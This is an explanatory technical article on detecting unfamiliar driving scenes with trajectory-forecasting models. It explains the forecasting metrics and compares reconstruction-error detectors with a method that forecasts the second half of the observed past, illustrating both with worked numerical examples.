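# Detecting unfamiliar driving scenes with motion forecasting models: reconstruction errors and gradient scores

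## How motion forecasting works and why unfamiliar scenes are hard to notice

Motion forecasting, also called trajectory prediction, means predicting the future positions of road users from their recent positions and a map. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) places it between perception, the part of a self-driving vehicle's software that detects and tracks other road users, and planning, the part that chooses the vehicle's own path. The planner needs forecasts of where others will be in a few seconds because a car takes time to change speed. Sudden changes can be uncomfortable or even dangerous for the passengers, as *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) points out.

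The leading forecasters are neural networks that learn from recorded driving, and any set of recordings covers only some cities, weather and behaviour. Scenes of the same kinds as those in the training data are called in-distribution (ID), and scenes of kinds that are missing or rare in that data are called out-of-distribution (OOD). The forecaster still outputs trajectories in an OOD scene, and these can be badly wrong but look reasonable.

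A post hoc method adds a warning to a finished forecaster without changing its weights or forecasts. Forecasters have an encoder, which turns a scene into a list of numbers, and a decoder, which turns those numbers into trajectories. Engineers can freeze the encoder, train a second decoder on its output, and use that decoder's error as an anomaly score. They can instead use the size of the error's gradient, which measures how much small changes inside the decoder affect the error. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) introduced the gradient version for trajectories, and almost all the evidence on it comes from that paper.

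### One car through a forecaster

*HiVT* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Hierarchical Vector Transformer, a forecaster that handles every road user in a scene in a single pass. A transformer is a network that learns how much to weight each part of its input when processing the other parts. De Vita and colleagues used HiVT, or a close variant, for all their tests on recorded driving. Newer forecasters have more capacity, but HiVT is still in use. *Active Client Selection in Federated Trajectory Prediction with Uncertainty-Awareness and Heterogeneous Complexity* (2026) pairs it, as the lightweight option, with a more recent network called HPNet.

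Suppose a car is approaching a junction. Argoverse, a public dataset of recorded driving, gives the car's position ten times a second. The forecasting network HiVT receives two seconds of these positions (20 in total), called the observed past, and forecasts the next three seconds (30 positions). The input consists of differences between positions: the car's step from one moment to the next, the arrows from the car to its neighbours, and the arrow from the start to the end of each nearby piece of lane. Shifting the whole scene a kilometre east therefore leaves the input unchanged. If a lorry briefly hides the car, *Supplementary Material for HiVT* (2022) describes filling the missing steps with zeros, which the network later replaces with a learned placeholder.

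The encoder first combines the car's movement with that of its neighbours within 50 metres, separately for each time step. It then merges the time steps into one summary and adds information about the nearby lanes, which help indicate where the car is heading. The result is the latent vector, a list of 64 numbers in the small version of HiVT and 128 in the large one. Another module passes information between cars that are further apart, and the decoder turns that module's output into six candidate trajectories. Each candidate has a weight, 30 future positions and a spread around each position. The six weights add up to one. For the car at the junction, a good forecast might put most of the weight on candidates that go straight on at various speeds and the rest on a right turn.

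Researchers can partly choose where the encoder ends. In *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) split HiVT before the module that links distant cars and counted that module as part of the decoder, so their latent vector describes one road user and its immediate surroundings. This choice affects detection because a detector that works from the latent vector can use only the information encoded in it.

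### Measuring how wrong a forecast is

Write the observed past as $X_{\text{past}} = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, where each $x_t$ is a position on the ground plane, and let $c$ stand for the map and the other road users. The encoder $e$ computes the latent vector $z = e(X_{\text{past}}, c)$. From $z$ the decoder computes a probability distribution over the future positions $x_{n+1}, \dots, x_N$. In the original HiVT each candidate is a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and fairly heavy tails. Wiederer and colleagues replaced it with the familiar bell-shaped Gaussian and called the result HiVT*. The whole output is then a Gaussian mixture:

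$$p(x_{n+1}, \dots, x_N \mid z) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \prod_{t=n+1}^{N} \mathcal{N}(x_t;\ \mu_{k,t},\ \sigma_{k,t}^2 I)$$

Here $K$ is the number of candidates, $\pi_k$ is the weight of candidate $k$, $\mu_{k,t}$ is its predicted position at time $t$, and $\sigma_{k,t}$ is the spread around that position. The identity matrix $I$ means the spread is equal in all directions. The product is over the time steps of one candidate, and the sum is over all candidates.

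Training needs a single number for how badly a forecast did. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the mixture gave to what actually happened:

$$\text{NLL} = -\log p(x_{n+1}, \dots, x_N \mid z)$$

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is low when a candidate with a decent weight ran close to the true path, and high when the model gave low probability to what happened. For a single candidate with spread $\sigma$ at a single moment, the formula reduces to $\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + d^2/(2\sigma^2)$, where $d$ is the distance in metres between the true and predicted positions. With a spread of 1 metre, a perfect hit gives an NLL of 1.8 and a miss by 3 metres gives 6.3. With a spread of 20 centimetres, a perfect hit gives −1.4, but the same 3-metre miss gives 111. A narrow forecast in the wrong place therefore gives by far the highest NLL. NLL values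 can be negative because a probability density, unlike a probability, can exceed one.

Average displacement error (ADE) is easier to picture. It is the mean distance in metres between a predicted trajectory $\hat{x}$ and the true one:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{N-n} \sum_{t=n+1}^{N} \lVert \hat{x}_t - x_t \rVert$$

When a model forecasts several candidates, its measured error depends on which ones are counted. Zhou and colleagues used minADE, which counts only the candidate whose endpoint is closest to the true one. The large HiVT had a minADE of 0.66 metres on the Argoverse validation scenes. This measure slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because nobody can pick the best candidate in advance. The weighted ADE avoids this problem by averaging the errors of all candidates according to their weights.

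Distances also have a flaw, which Malinin and colleagues worked out. At a T-junction where half the cars turn left and half turn right, the forecast with the lowest expected weighted ADE sends every car straight on, where there is no road, because the middle path is never very far from either turn. Such a forecast does not get a low NLL. In Malinin and colleagues' numerical example with two equally likely outcomes, 20 units apart, the expected NLL (shifted so that its minimum is zero) was about 1 for a forecast that contained both outcomes and about 51 for a forecast halfway between them.

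### Unfamiliar scenes and uncertain ones

Environmental shift means that a scene has surroundings missing from the training data, such as another city, an unseen road layout or snow. It is routine in the industry because, as Malinin and colleagues note, most companies concentrate their test fleets in a few places and meet new conditions whenever they expand. Behavioural shift means that road users move in ways missing from the training data, for example by breaking traffic rules, or by turning left when the training set contained no left turns. The two shifts often occur together. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) gives the example of a snow-covered intersection, where the snow changes road friction, visibility and how nearby drivers behave.

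Snow also shows how little of an unfamiliar scene may reach the forecaster. HiVT receives positions and lanes, but no camera images or weather data. A snowy street has the same lanes as a dry one, so snow changes the input only by making cars brake earlier, keep longer gaps or occasionally slide. A new city is easier to notice because the model receives its map, but much of any city consists of straight roads with cars driving along them.

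A familiar scene can still be unpredictable. At a T-junction, a driver who fails to indicate may turn either way, and more recordings of T-junctions would not settle which. This is usually called aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data, so more data can reduce it. Either kind can produce a large forecast error, but a detector of unfamiliar scenes should respond only to the epistemic kind. Wiederer and colleagues therefore built separate modules for novelty and expected error. They argued that a novel scene needs careful treatment even when the estimated uncertainty is low.

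A forecaster's own uncertainty is not a reliable way to detect unfamiliar scenes. A wide fan of candidate trajectories is normal at a familiar junction, so width alone is a poor sign of novelty. A worse problem is that failures under shift are often silent, according to Guo and Su: accuracy collapses, but the trajectories remain spatially plausible and the reported uncertainty does not rise. Malinin and colleagues found that the uncertainty scores of their baseline forecasters did poorly at separating shifted scenes from familiar ones in their dataset of recorded driving, also named Shifts. They thought this was possibly because all the scenes had so much inherent uncertainty.

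Unfamiliar scenes also don't always lead to bad forecasts. On the same dataset, Wiederer and colleagues measured a weighted ADE for HiVT* of 1.03 metres in ID scenes and 1.23 metres in OOD scenes, while the average NLL rose from −20.4 to −16.4. An increase of a fifth in the average distance leaves room for many OOD scenes that the model forecasts well and many ID scenes that it gets wrong. The ID scenes they illustrate include a lane change and a right turn that HiVT* missed. Because unfamiliar scenes and badly forecast scenes only partly overlap, a detector of one is only a rough detector of the other.

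### The missing future

The NLL can't serve as a warning signal on the road, because computing it requires the future positions that the model is forecasting. It would otherwise seem a natural choice, since it takes the whole output into account and rises steeply when the forecast is confident and wrong. During training it is easy to compute because the recordings include the future. A five-second Argoverse scene is cut after two seconds, and the forecast is compared with the remaining three.

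Wang and colleagues note that the vehicle keeps tracking its surroundings, so it can check earlier forecasts against what actually happened, but only after a delay. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 42 metres in three seconds, and the planner acts on the forecast during that time. A monitor could start comparing after the first tenth of a second, but Guo and Su (2025) observe in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* that errors over such short intervals may be small and build up only as the interaction unfolds. They also argue that checking the sensor data frame by frame can miss a wrong forecast, because planners act on predicted futures and not on raw scenes.

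There are three ways round the problem:

- Reconstruct the input: a decoder tries to reproduce the observed past from the latent vector, and the difference between the two, the reconstruction error, is available at once.
- Forecast part of the observed past: a decoder predicts the second half of it from the first half, and since the second half has already happened, the loss is again available at once.
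- Wait for the outcome: a monitor compares each forecast with what the road users then did and raises an alarm when the errors change character.

Reconstruction and past forecasting give a score at the moment of the forecast, but they measure something other than the forecast's own error. How much this matters depends on the kind of shift. Wang and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, where the inputs change, from concept shift, where the relation between input and future changes. If drivers in a new city respond differently to an ordinary-looking situation, but have not yet begun to do so, the observed past shows no sign of the difference, and only the outcome can reveal it. A past-forecasting decoder might catch such drivers if the difference already shows between the first and second halves of the past.

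### Grading a detector

Each of these methods gives every scene a score, which should be higher for OOD scenes than for ID scenes. The most common measure of how well a score separates the two is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD scenes caught against the share of ID scenes wrongly flagged at each alarm threshold. The area is the probability that a random OOD scene scores higher than a random ID scene. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and random guessing gives 50%. A result well below 50% means that ID scenes tend to score higher than OOD scenes.

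Suppose three ID scenes score 1, 2 and 5, and three OOD scenes score 3, 6 and 8. That makes nine pairs of one ID and one OOD scene. The OOD scene with a score of 3 scores higher than two of the ID scenes, and the other two OOD scenes score higher than all three. The OOD scene has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 89%. The AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so multiplying every score by a hundred would not change it.

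A more practical measure is FPR95, the share of ID scenes flagged by mistake when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of OOD scenes. With only three OOD scenes, catching 95% means catching all of them, so the threshold can be no higher than 3. The ID scene with a score of 5 then triggers a false alarm, and the FPR95 is one in three, or 33%. A threshold of 6 would have produced no false alarms but missed one OOD scene. A single OOD scene with a low score can thus greatly increase the FPR95 while only slightly reducing the AUROC. Guo and Su report both figures for their monitors, whereas De Vita and colleagues report only the AUROC. Neither figure accounts for how rare OOD scenes are in ordinary traffic, which has a large effect on how many alarms are false.

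## Reconstruction error from a decoder trained on a frozen encoder

Reconstruction usually relies on an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder and a decoder trained together to copy their input. Engineers train it on normal data and assume it will copy abnormal inputs less accurately. A trained forecaster already contains an encoder, so engineers need to train only a new decoder.

### From latent vector to score

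With the forecaster's encoder $e$ frozen, a new decoder $r$ learns, from ID scenes alone, to turn the latent vector back into the observed past:

$$\hat{X}_{\text{past}} = r(e(X_{\text{past}}, c)), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{AE}} = \lVert X_{\text{past}} - \hat{X}_{\text{past}} \rVert^2$$

Training adjusts only the weights of $r$. On the road, the vehicle runs the same computation on each new scene and uses the loss as the anomaly score. The method needs no labels or examples of OOD scenes, because the target for each reconstruction is the input track itself.

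A plain autoencoder can reach a low loss just by passing its input through. A masked autoencoder prevents this by hiding some of the time steps. Let $M$ contain a one for each visible step and a zero for each hidden one, and let $\odot$ stand for multiplication entry by entry. The network receives $M \odot X_{\text{past}}$, and the loss counts only the hidden steps:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MAE}} = \lVert (1 - M) \odot (X_{\text{past}} - \hat{X}_{\text{past}}) \rVert^2$$

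If the mask hides a car's position at 0.5 seconds, the decoder has to infer it from the positions before and after. That is easy for a car driving steadily and harder for one that brakes at that moment. De Vita and colleagues compared their own method with both kinds of autoencoder. Their masks hid half of the steps at random.

### An earlier version for camera images

Hornauer, Holzbock and Belagiannis (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Monocular Depth Estimation*, attached a second decoder to models that estimate the distance to every pixel from a single image. These models also become less accurate on unfamiliar input. The average relative error of one model, Monodepth2, rose from 9% on images of real German streets to about 30% on computer-generated ones.

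The researchers froze the depth encoder and built a new decoder with the same layout as the depth decoder, but without its weights. They changed the last layer to output three colour values per pixel instead of one depth value. They trained the new decoder to minimise the average absolute difference between the original and rebuilt images. To score an image, they took the largest of the three colour errors at each pixel and averaged these over the image.

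Some of the depth models were trained on NYU Depth V2, a dataset of indoor scenes, and others on KITTI, a dataset of driving in Germany. The OOD images for NYU were 300 outdoor scenes, such as cliffs and harbours, from the Places dataset. KITTI had three OOD sets of 300 images each: indoor scenes from Places, Indian roads, and computer-generated streets from virtual KITTI.

The four baselines used existing uncertainty estimates as scores. Post-processing measures the spread between two outputs for the same image. The log-likelihood method trains the depth model to predict its own error, while BayesCap adds a second network to predict the error of an already trained model. Monte Carlo dropout runs the model several times with random units switched off and measures how much the outputs vary.

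| Depth model | Training data | OOD images | AUROC of reconstruction error | AUROC of best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | NYU | Outdoor scenes | 74.8% | 77.3% (log-likelihood) |
| Pixelformer | NYU | Outdoor scenes | 93.2% | 88.1% (dropout) |
| Monodepth2 | KITTI | Indoor scenes | 99.4% | 97.4% (post-processing) |
| Monodepth2 | KITTI | Indian roads | 89.3% | 59.6% (post-processing) |
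| Monodepth2 | KITTI | Virtual KITTI | 99.4% | 76.0% (post-processing) |
| MonoViT | KITTI | Indoor scenes | 99.7% | 94.2% (post-processing) |
| MonoViT | KITTI | Indian roads | 96.0% | 64.2% (dropout) |
| MonoViT | KITTI | Virtual KITTI | 97.5% | 68.0% (post-processing) |

Images of Indian roads are a more realistic test than images of bathrooms, which are easy to detect as unfamiliar. The method's lead over the baselines was largest on the Indian images, but a threshold that accepted 95% of the KITTI images also accepted 25% of the Indian ones with Monodepth2 and 15% with MonoViT.

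Hornauer and colleagues then tested whether the frozen encoder mattered by training ordinary autoencoders from scratch on KITTI, so that the encoder learned only to help copy images. These autoencoders copied both familiar and unfamiliar images well, so their reconstruction errors separated the two poorly. Averaged over the three OOD sets, the AUROC was 52.2% with the Monodepth2 architecture and 35.0% with MonoViT, against 96.0% and 97.7% for the post hoc decoders.

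In a third variant, the depth model and the image decoder were trained together. Detection was about as good (98.6% and 94.2%), but the depth estimates became worse, with Monodepth2's relative error rising from 9.0% to 10.1%. Successful detection therefore seems to come from features that serve depth estimation. Freezing the encoder also left the depth estimates unchanged.

The decoder rebuilt OOD images with correct outlines but wrong colours. A plausible reason is that estimating depth doesn't require exact colours, so the depth model's features don't preserve them and the decoder fills in colours typical of KITTI. The same effect can occur without a frozen encoder. In *The model is the message* (2025), an autoencoder trained on pictures from Mastcam, a Mars rover's camera, rebuilt a photograph of sunflowers with recognisable shapes in Martian colours.

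Forecasting features may lose much less of their input than depth features do, in which case a decoder could reconstruct unfamiliar tracks as accurately as familiar ones. Unlike an image, a track has no colours to reconstruct. A forecaster needs a car's position and speed, and for most cars these are nearly everything a two-second track contains. The small HiVT's latent vector has 64 numbers, more than the 40 coordinates of the observed past, although it must also encode neighbours and lanes.

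### Reconstruction on trajectories

Researchers had applied autoencoders to tracks before. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models* (Lyu, Fu and Bayen, 2026) lists several examples, including one for abnormal lane changes. The paper's own detector instead compares forecasts with what happened next.

*A Benchmark for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories* (Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2022) introduced a common test, R-U-MAAD. Real recordings contain few anomalies, and staging them on a road is dangerous. The researchers therefore replayed Argoverse scenes in a simulator and had a person steer one car with a keyboard while the other cars followed their recorded paths. The benchmark has 80 normal and 80 abnormal test sequences. Its 13 kinds of anomaly include driving against the traffic, tailgating, leaving the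 road and abandoning a turn halfway. A person drove the normal sequences too, so a detector can't do well merely by recognising the simulated car.

Wiederer and colleagues compared 11 methods, each given 1.6 seconds of motion. Three were deep autoencoders whose encoder and decoder had trained together on ordinary Argoverse recordings. The best, which took neighbouring cars into account, had an AUROC of 76.8%. One given only a single car's track reached 76.6%, and one given neighbours and the map reached 75.3%, so the extra context barely helped. Six other methods learned what normal latent vectors look like and scored new ones by their distance from a boundary or a centre. Their AUROCs ranged from 50.5% to 72.9%.

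The remaining two methods involved no learning. One extended the car's initial velocity in a straight line and measured how far the real track departed from it. The other compared the real track with points spaced evenly between its first and last positions. They reached 72.3% and 73.1%, less than five points below the best autoencoder. Much of what the autoencoders detected was apparently a departure from driving straight at a steady speed. Such departures are also common in ordinary traffic.

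The autoencoders had a clearer lead on the researchers' preferred measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how many alarms are correct. The best autoencoder scored 59.7%, and the better straight-line method scored 50.5%. Random alarms would have scored about 20%, because about 20% of the time steps were abnormal.

Jiao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Representation for Anomaly Detection of Vehicle Trajectories*, came closer to the frozen-encoder method. They trained a feature extractor for forecasting, fixed its weights, and put a small autoencoder on top of its 128 output features. The small encoder compresses these features to ten numbers, some with a prescribed meaning. Three describe whether the car is going straight, left or right, and one describes how closely it follows the vehicle ahead. The other six are free. From these ten numbers a decoder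 rebuilds the track. Its loss for an error of size $d$ is

$$\ell(d) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2} d^2 & \text{if } d < 1 \\ d - \tfrac{1}{2} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

so a few large errors dominate the training less than they would with a squared loss.

Jiao and colleagues' detector had an AUROC between 77% and 83% on two Argoverse datasets, against 54% to 64% for the other methods that used no labelled anomalies. The anomalies were normal tracks that an optimisation algorithm had altered slightly to mislead a forecaster, and they looked almost normal to the human eye. The results are therefore weak evidence that the detector would recognise new cities or rare manoeuvres. Jiao and colleagues also didn't compare the detector with plain reconstruction from the same features, so it is unclear how much the prescribed meanings contributed to these figures.

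### A fast car with no error

A small example shows how an autoencoder can reproduce a track unlike any in its training data. Suppose that every car in the training data drives along a straight road at a constant speed between 0 and 15 metres per second. The input consists of 20 positions, one every tenth of a second, in metres from the starting point. A track at speed $v$ is then

$$x = v\,u, \qquad u = (0.1,\ 0.2,\ \dots,\ 2.0)$$

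Take a linear autoencoder, which only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up, and give it a single latent number $z$. Training leads to this solution, or to an equivalent one with $z$ rescaled:

$$z = \frac{u \cdot x}{u \cdot u}, \qquad \hat{x} = z\,u$$

The latent number is the speed of the constant-speed track that best fits the input. All training tracks have an error of zero. A car at 30 metres per second gives $z = 30$ and $\hat{x} = 30u$, so its error is also zero, although it is twice as fast as any car in the training data.

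Suppose a car travels at a familiar 10 metres per second, but an imprecise tracker reports its positions as alternately 0.2 metres too far back and too far forward. The encoder gives $z = 10.007$. The decoder can produce only smooth tracks, so it misses each reported position by about 0.2 metres, for a mean squared error of 0.04. This ordinary car therefore gets a higher anomaly score than the one travelling at 30 metres per second.

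Speed has no effect on the score, so a fast car and a slow one with the same jitter have identical errors. If measurements were equally noisy at all speeds, the AUROC for telling fast cars from slow ones would be 50%. Masking wouldn't help, because doubling the input of a linear network doubles its output. A network that fills a given set of gaps correctly at 15 metres per second therefore also does so at 30.

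Real forecasters are nonlinear and real tracks are more varied, so the example can't predict how an actual detector will perform. De Vita and colleagues did find that both reconstruction errors performed at chance level on the Shifts dataset, but the same kinds of error worked well for some simulated collisions.

*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that autoencoders can accurately reconstruct points far from their training data. A linear autoencoder with $d$ latent numbers has zero error on every point of the $d$-dimensional flat space that best fits its training data. This space extends without limit, so it includes points arbitrarily far from the data. Many nonlinear networks have the same problem because they use rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. As inputs move beyond the training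 data, the same units can keep outputting zero while the rest pass their inputs through, and the network then behaves like a linear one.

Bouman and Heskes also trained an image autoencoder with a two-dimensional latent space on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s. By decoding points from that space, they found an image that resembled none of the three digits but had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error of any training image was 8.47. Reconstruction error can also miss unfamiliar inputs that lie between groups of familiar data. An autoencoder trained on 0s and 1s reconstructed a blend of the two almost perfectly.

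Both images came from a search for failures, so they show that an autoencoder can miss anomalies but not how often it misses real ones. The failures depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and some disappeared after one round of training and came back after the next. An engineer who has only normal data can't accurately judge whether a particular autoencoder will miss future anomalies.

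### Complicated inputs and unfamiliar ones

The jittery car shows the opposite mistake, where a familiar input has a high error. Some inputs are hard to reconstruct because they contain a lot of detail, and De Vita and colleagues' main objection to reconstruction is that a high error can reflect complexity rather than novelty. A car that brakes, swerves round a parked van and accelerates again is common in a city, but its track is harder to reconstruct than that of a car driving steadily the wrong way along a motorway.

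Swapping the familiar and unfamiliar classes can greatly change how well reconstruction error detects the unfamiliar one, which suggests that the error doesn't measure only novelty. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (2026) reports an example from particle physics. An autoencoder trained on ordinary jets, which are sprays of particles, flags the more complex jets that come from top quarks, but one trained on top-quark jets struggles to flag ordinary jets.

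Photographs show a similar pattern. Jiang, Ge and colleagues, in *READ* (2023), trained an autoencoder on photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset and sorted unfamiliar images by how far a lossless algorithm could compress them. Unfamiliar images simpler than nearly all the training images tended to have lower reconstruction errors than familiar ones, and those of ordinary complexity had similar errors. Only the more complex ones had higher errors, which the method assumes all unfamiliar images will have. Other scores have this weakness too. In a comparison on CIFAR-10 in *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), every OOD score except the one the paper proposes varied strongly with image complexity.

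In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on sharp photographs and tested them on noisy, blurred, rainy and underwater ones. A variational autoencoder, which adds random variation to its latent vectors during training, rebuilt blurred images more accurately than sharp ones because blur removes fine detail. Its AUROC for blur was 13%, so inverting the score would have made a good blur detector. The plain autoencoder's AUROC averaged 50.4% over all 16 test settings.

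Ordinary training lowers the error on familiar data but does nothing to raise it on unfamiliar data. According to *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025), the error would ideally rise as inputs became rarer in the training data, but minimising the loss on normal data doesn't guarantee this. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for detectors in reinforcement learning, therefore warns against treating reconstruction error as a calibrated probability that something is abnormal.

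### Combining the error with other information

Jiang and colleagues responded by using the error as one part of a larger score. They pass the original and rebuilt images through a trained classifier and measure the distance between the two feature vectors, so differences between the images count according to how much they affect the classifier's features. They then add the distance from the original image's features to those of the nearest known class.

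With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, most of the performance came from the class distance, which alone had an average AUROC of 90.2%, compared with 75.4% for the reconstruction part alone and 90.8% for the sum. Adding the reconstruction part helped more at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, where it reduced the share of OOD images wrongly accepted from 46.3% to 37.6%. Halving the weight of the reconstruction part for images of ordinary complexity raised the AUROC of the sum to 92.3%.

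A similar score for a forecaster could be computed by encoding the rebuilt track and comparing its latent vector with that of the original track. A forecaster has no classes, though, so the second part of the score would need another way to describe where familiar latent vectors lie.

Yamaç and colleagues changed the training instead. In their account, an autoencoder that can reproduce too much will copy anomalies, and one with too little capacity will lose details of normal inputs and give those high errors. Adjusting the size of the latent vector trades one failure against the other. Their remedy is to damage a normal input $s$ slightly, giving $\tilde{s}$, and to train the network's output $\hat{s}$ for the damaged version with the loss

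$$\mathcal{L} = d(\hat{s}, s) + \max\bigl(0,\ \alpha\, d(\tilde{s}, s) - d(\hat{s}, \tilde{s})\bigr)$$

Here $d$ is a distance and $\alpha$ sets a margin. The first term pulls the output towards the clean input, and the second pushes it away from the damaged input until the distance between them is at least $\alpha$ times the size of the damage. On the degraded photographs, the average AUROC rose from 50.4% to 92.9%. The training damage included blur and noise, so the tests on blur and noise were partly familiar. It included no rain or underwater images, but the method still reached 94.6% on rain and 96.7% on underwater images.

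The theoretical guarantee covers only the kinds of damage used in training, so applying the method to trajectories would require choosing the right kind. A decoder that has learned to remove jitter, the obvious choice, could still copy a smooth track at 30 metres per second without error.

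## Forecasting the second half of the observed past from the first

In reconstruction, the encoder's input already contains everything the decoder has to output. De Vita and colleagues removed this shortcut by giving the encoder only the first half of a car's track and training a new decoder to predict the second half.

### The procedure

The observed past has 25 positions in the Shifts dataset, at five per second, and 20 in Argoverse, at ten per second. De Vita and colleagues process each track in five steps:

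1. Split the track into a first half $X_1 = (x_1, \dots, x_m)$ and a second half $X_2 = (x_{m+1}, \dots, x_n)$. The halves have 12 and 13 positions on Shifts, and 10 each on Argoverse.
2. Stretch both halves by linear interpolation, which places new points on the straight lines between the recorded ones. The first half grows to the length the encoder normally receives (25 points on Shifts, 20 on Argoverse). The second grows to the length the forecaster normally predicts (25 and 30).
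3. Pass the stretched first half $\tilde{X}_1$ and the context $c$ through the frozen encoder, which gives $z_1 = e(\tilde{X}_1, c)$.
4. Let the new decoder turn $z_1$ into a Gaussian mixture over the positions of the stretched second half $\tilde{X}_2$.
5. Compute the NLL of the positions the car actually took:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{past}} = -\log p(\tilde{X}_2 \mid z_1)$$

During training, this loss adjusts only the new decoder's weights. On the road, the vehicle runs the same five steps but leaves all weights unchanged. The loss could then serve as the anomaly score, although De Vita and colleagues prefer the size of its gradient.

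The new decoder has the same architecture as the forecaster's own decoder but separate weights. For Shifts, De Vita and colleagues used the encoder that Wiederer and colleagues had trained only on dry-weather scenes from Moscow. Training the new decoder, like training for reconstruction, requires no labels or OOD scenes. It also doesn't require the part of the recording that the forecaster learned to predict, so five seconds of a Shifts scene are enough, while the forecaster needed ten.

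This method leaves the encoder and the original decoder unchanged, and the forecaster still runs on the full observed past, so the original forecasts stay the same. It does take extra computation, because half a track gives a different latent vector from the whole track and the encoder has to run a second time. The two detectors that Wiederer and colleagues attached to the same encoder avoid this second run by reusing the latent vector from the forecast. Together they added 0.14 milliseconds, or about 5%, to the running time.

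In the simulator experiments, by contrast, De Vita and colleagues apparently trained an encoder and a decoder together to predict the last five steps of each track, so those experiments don't show what a frozen forecasting encoder can do.

### Continuing a motion instead of copying it

A decoder that reconstructs the track may need to do little more than read the coordinates out of the latent vector. Forecasting the second half of the past requires the decoder to predict where the car went next, and the encoder's features were meant to help with that kind of prediction.

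Random masking, as in a masked autoencoder, falls between the two, because visible positions usually surround the hidden ones. If a random mask hides 10 of 20 steps, about 79% of the hidden steps away from the ends of the track are next to a visible step, compared with only one of the ten hidden steps when the mask hides the second half.

Suppose a car drives steadily for the first half of an Argoverse track and then brakes at 4 m/s². If one position during the braking is missing, the midpoint of its two neighbours is only 2 centimetres off. A forecast that assumes constant speed is 2 metres off after one second of braking. Past forecasting is therefore far more sensitive to a change in motion than filling in a missing position is, whether or not the change is unfamiliar.

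Other researchers have used masking to train better forecasters. *Traj-MAE* (2023) hides random parts of the track and the map and trains a network to restore them. *Forecast-MAE* (2023) hides either the whole history or the whole future of a road user, so the network must predict the future from the history or the history from the future. *Masked Trajectory Models for Prediction, Representation, and Control* (2023) keeps random masking but requires the network to predict at least one element using only earlier ones. De Vita and colleagues require this for the entire second half of the observed past.

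Forecasting is worse than copying at handling familiar scenes with an unpredictable second half, such as a driver pulling out at a T-junction. A mixture keeps the penalty small as long as one candidate is close to what happened. If the decoder gives the left turn a weight of 20% and the car follows that candidate, the NLL is only about 1.6 higher than it would be with all the weight on the left turn. The penalty is much larger when no candidate is close, which can also happen in familiar scenes.

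The new task also doesn't solve the problem of the fast car, which a linear autoencoder copied without error. A linear forecaster would estimate the speed from the first half, extend the track at that speed, and again have an error of zero. The ordinary car with jittery measurements would still have the larger error, because no model can forecast jitter. A real decoder is nonlinear and also predicts a spread, so it may behave differently. Still, the example shows that a forecasting loss doesn't necessarily measure novelty, and on Shifts the loss alone did barely better than chance.

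### How stretching changes the apparent speed

Zhou and colleagues describe how HiVT adds a learned marker to each time step to record its place in the sequence, so the model needs a track of fixed length. Transformer forecasters lose accuracy when they receive fewer steps than in training. Xu and Fu (2024), in *Adapting to Length Shift*, traced much of this loss to such markers and to layer normalisation, which rescales features using statistics that vary with track length.

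In *TaPD*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy forecasters lose on Argoverse when they see fewer steps. DeMo, a newer forecaster, was trained on 20 steps and had a minADE of 0.606 metres with all 20 and 0.662 metres with only the last 10. A copy trained on 10 steps had a minADE of 0.634 metres with 10. About half of the increase came from the mismatch between training and test lengths, and the rest from having less information. With 10 steps, HiVT had a minADE of 0.768 metres with the mismatch and 0.738 metres without it.

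Stretching keeps the number of steps the same but makes each step shorter. HiVT's motion input consists of these steps at a fixed time interval, so the car appears to move more slowly. De Vita and colleagues did not test how this slowdown affects detection, and the calculation below is not from their paper.

Assume that interpolation leaves the first and last points of each half in place. Twelve points have 11 intervals between them, and 25 points have 24. Each stretched step therefore covers

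$$\frac{12 - 1}{25 - 1} = \frac{11}{24} \approx 46\%$$

of the distance of a recorded step. On Shifts, a car at 20 metres per second moves 4 metres in each recorded step of 0.2 seconds. After stretching it moves 1.83 metres per step, which the encoder would normally receive only from a car at about 9 metres per second. A car at 72 kilometres an hour has become one at 33.

| Track segment | Points before and after stretching | Length of a stretched step | Apparent speed of a car at 20 m/s |
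|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts, first half | 12 → 25 | 46% | 9.2 m/s |
| Shifts, second half | 13 → 25 | 50% | 10.0 m/s |
| Argoverse, first half | 10 → 20 | 47% | 9.5 m/s |
| Argoverse, second half | 10 → 30 | 31% | 6.2 m/s |

Acceleration shrinks by the square of the ratio, so braking at 4 m/s² on Shifts becomes braking at about 0.8 m/s². It also becomes uneven, because stretched steps that fall between the same two recorded points have equal lengths. The encoder therefore receives smooth braking as a series of constant speeds with sudden drops between them. The path on the ground stays almost the same, so a bend keeps its radius, but the car seems to take about twice as long to drive round it.

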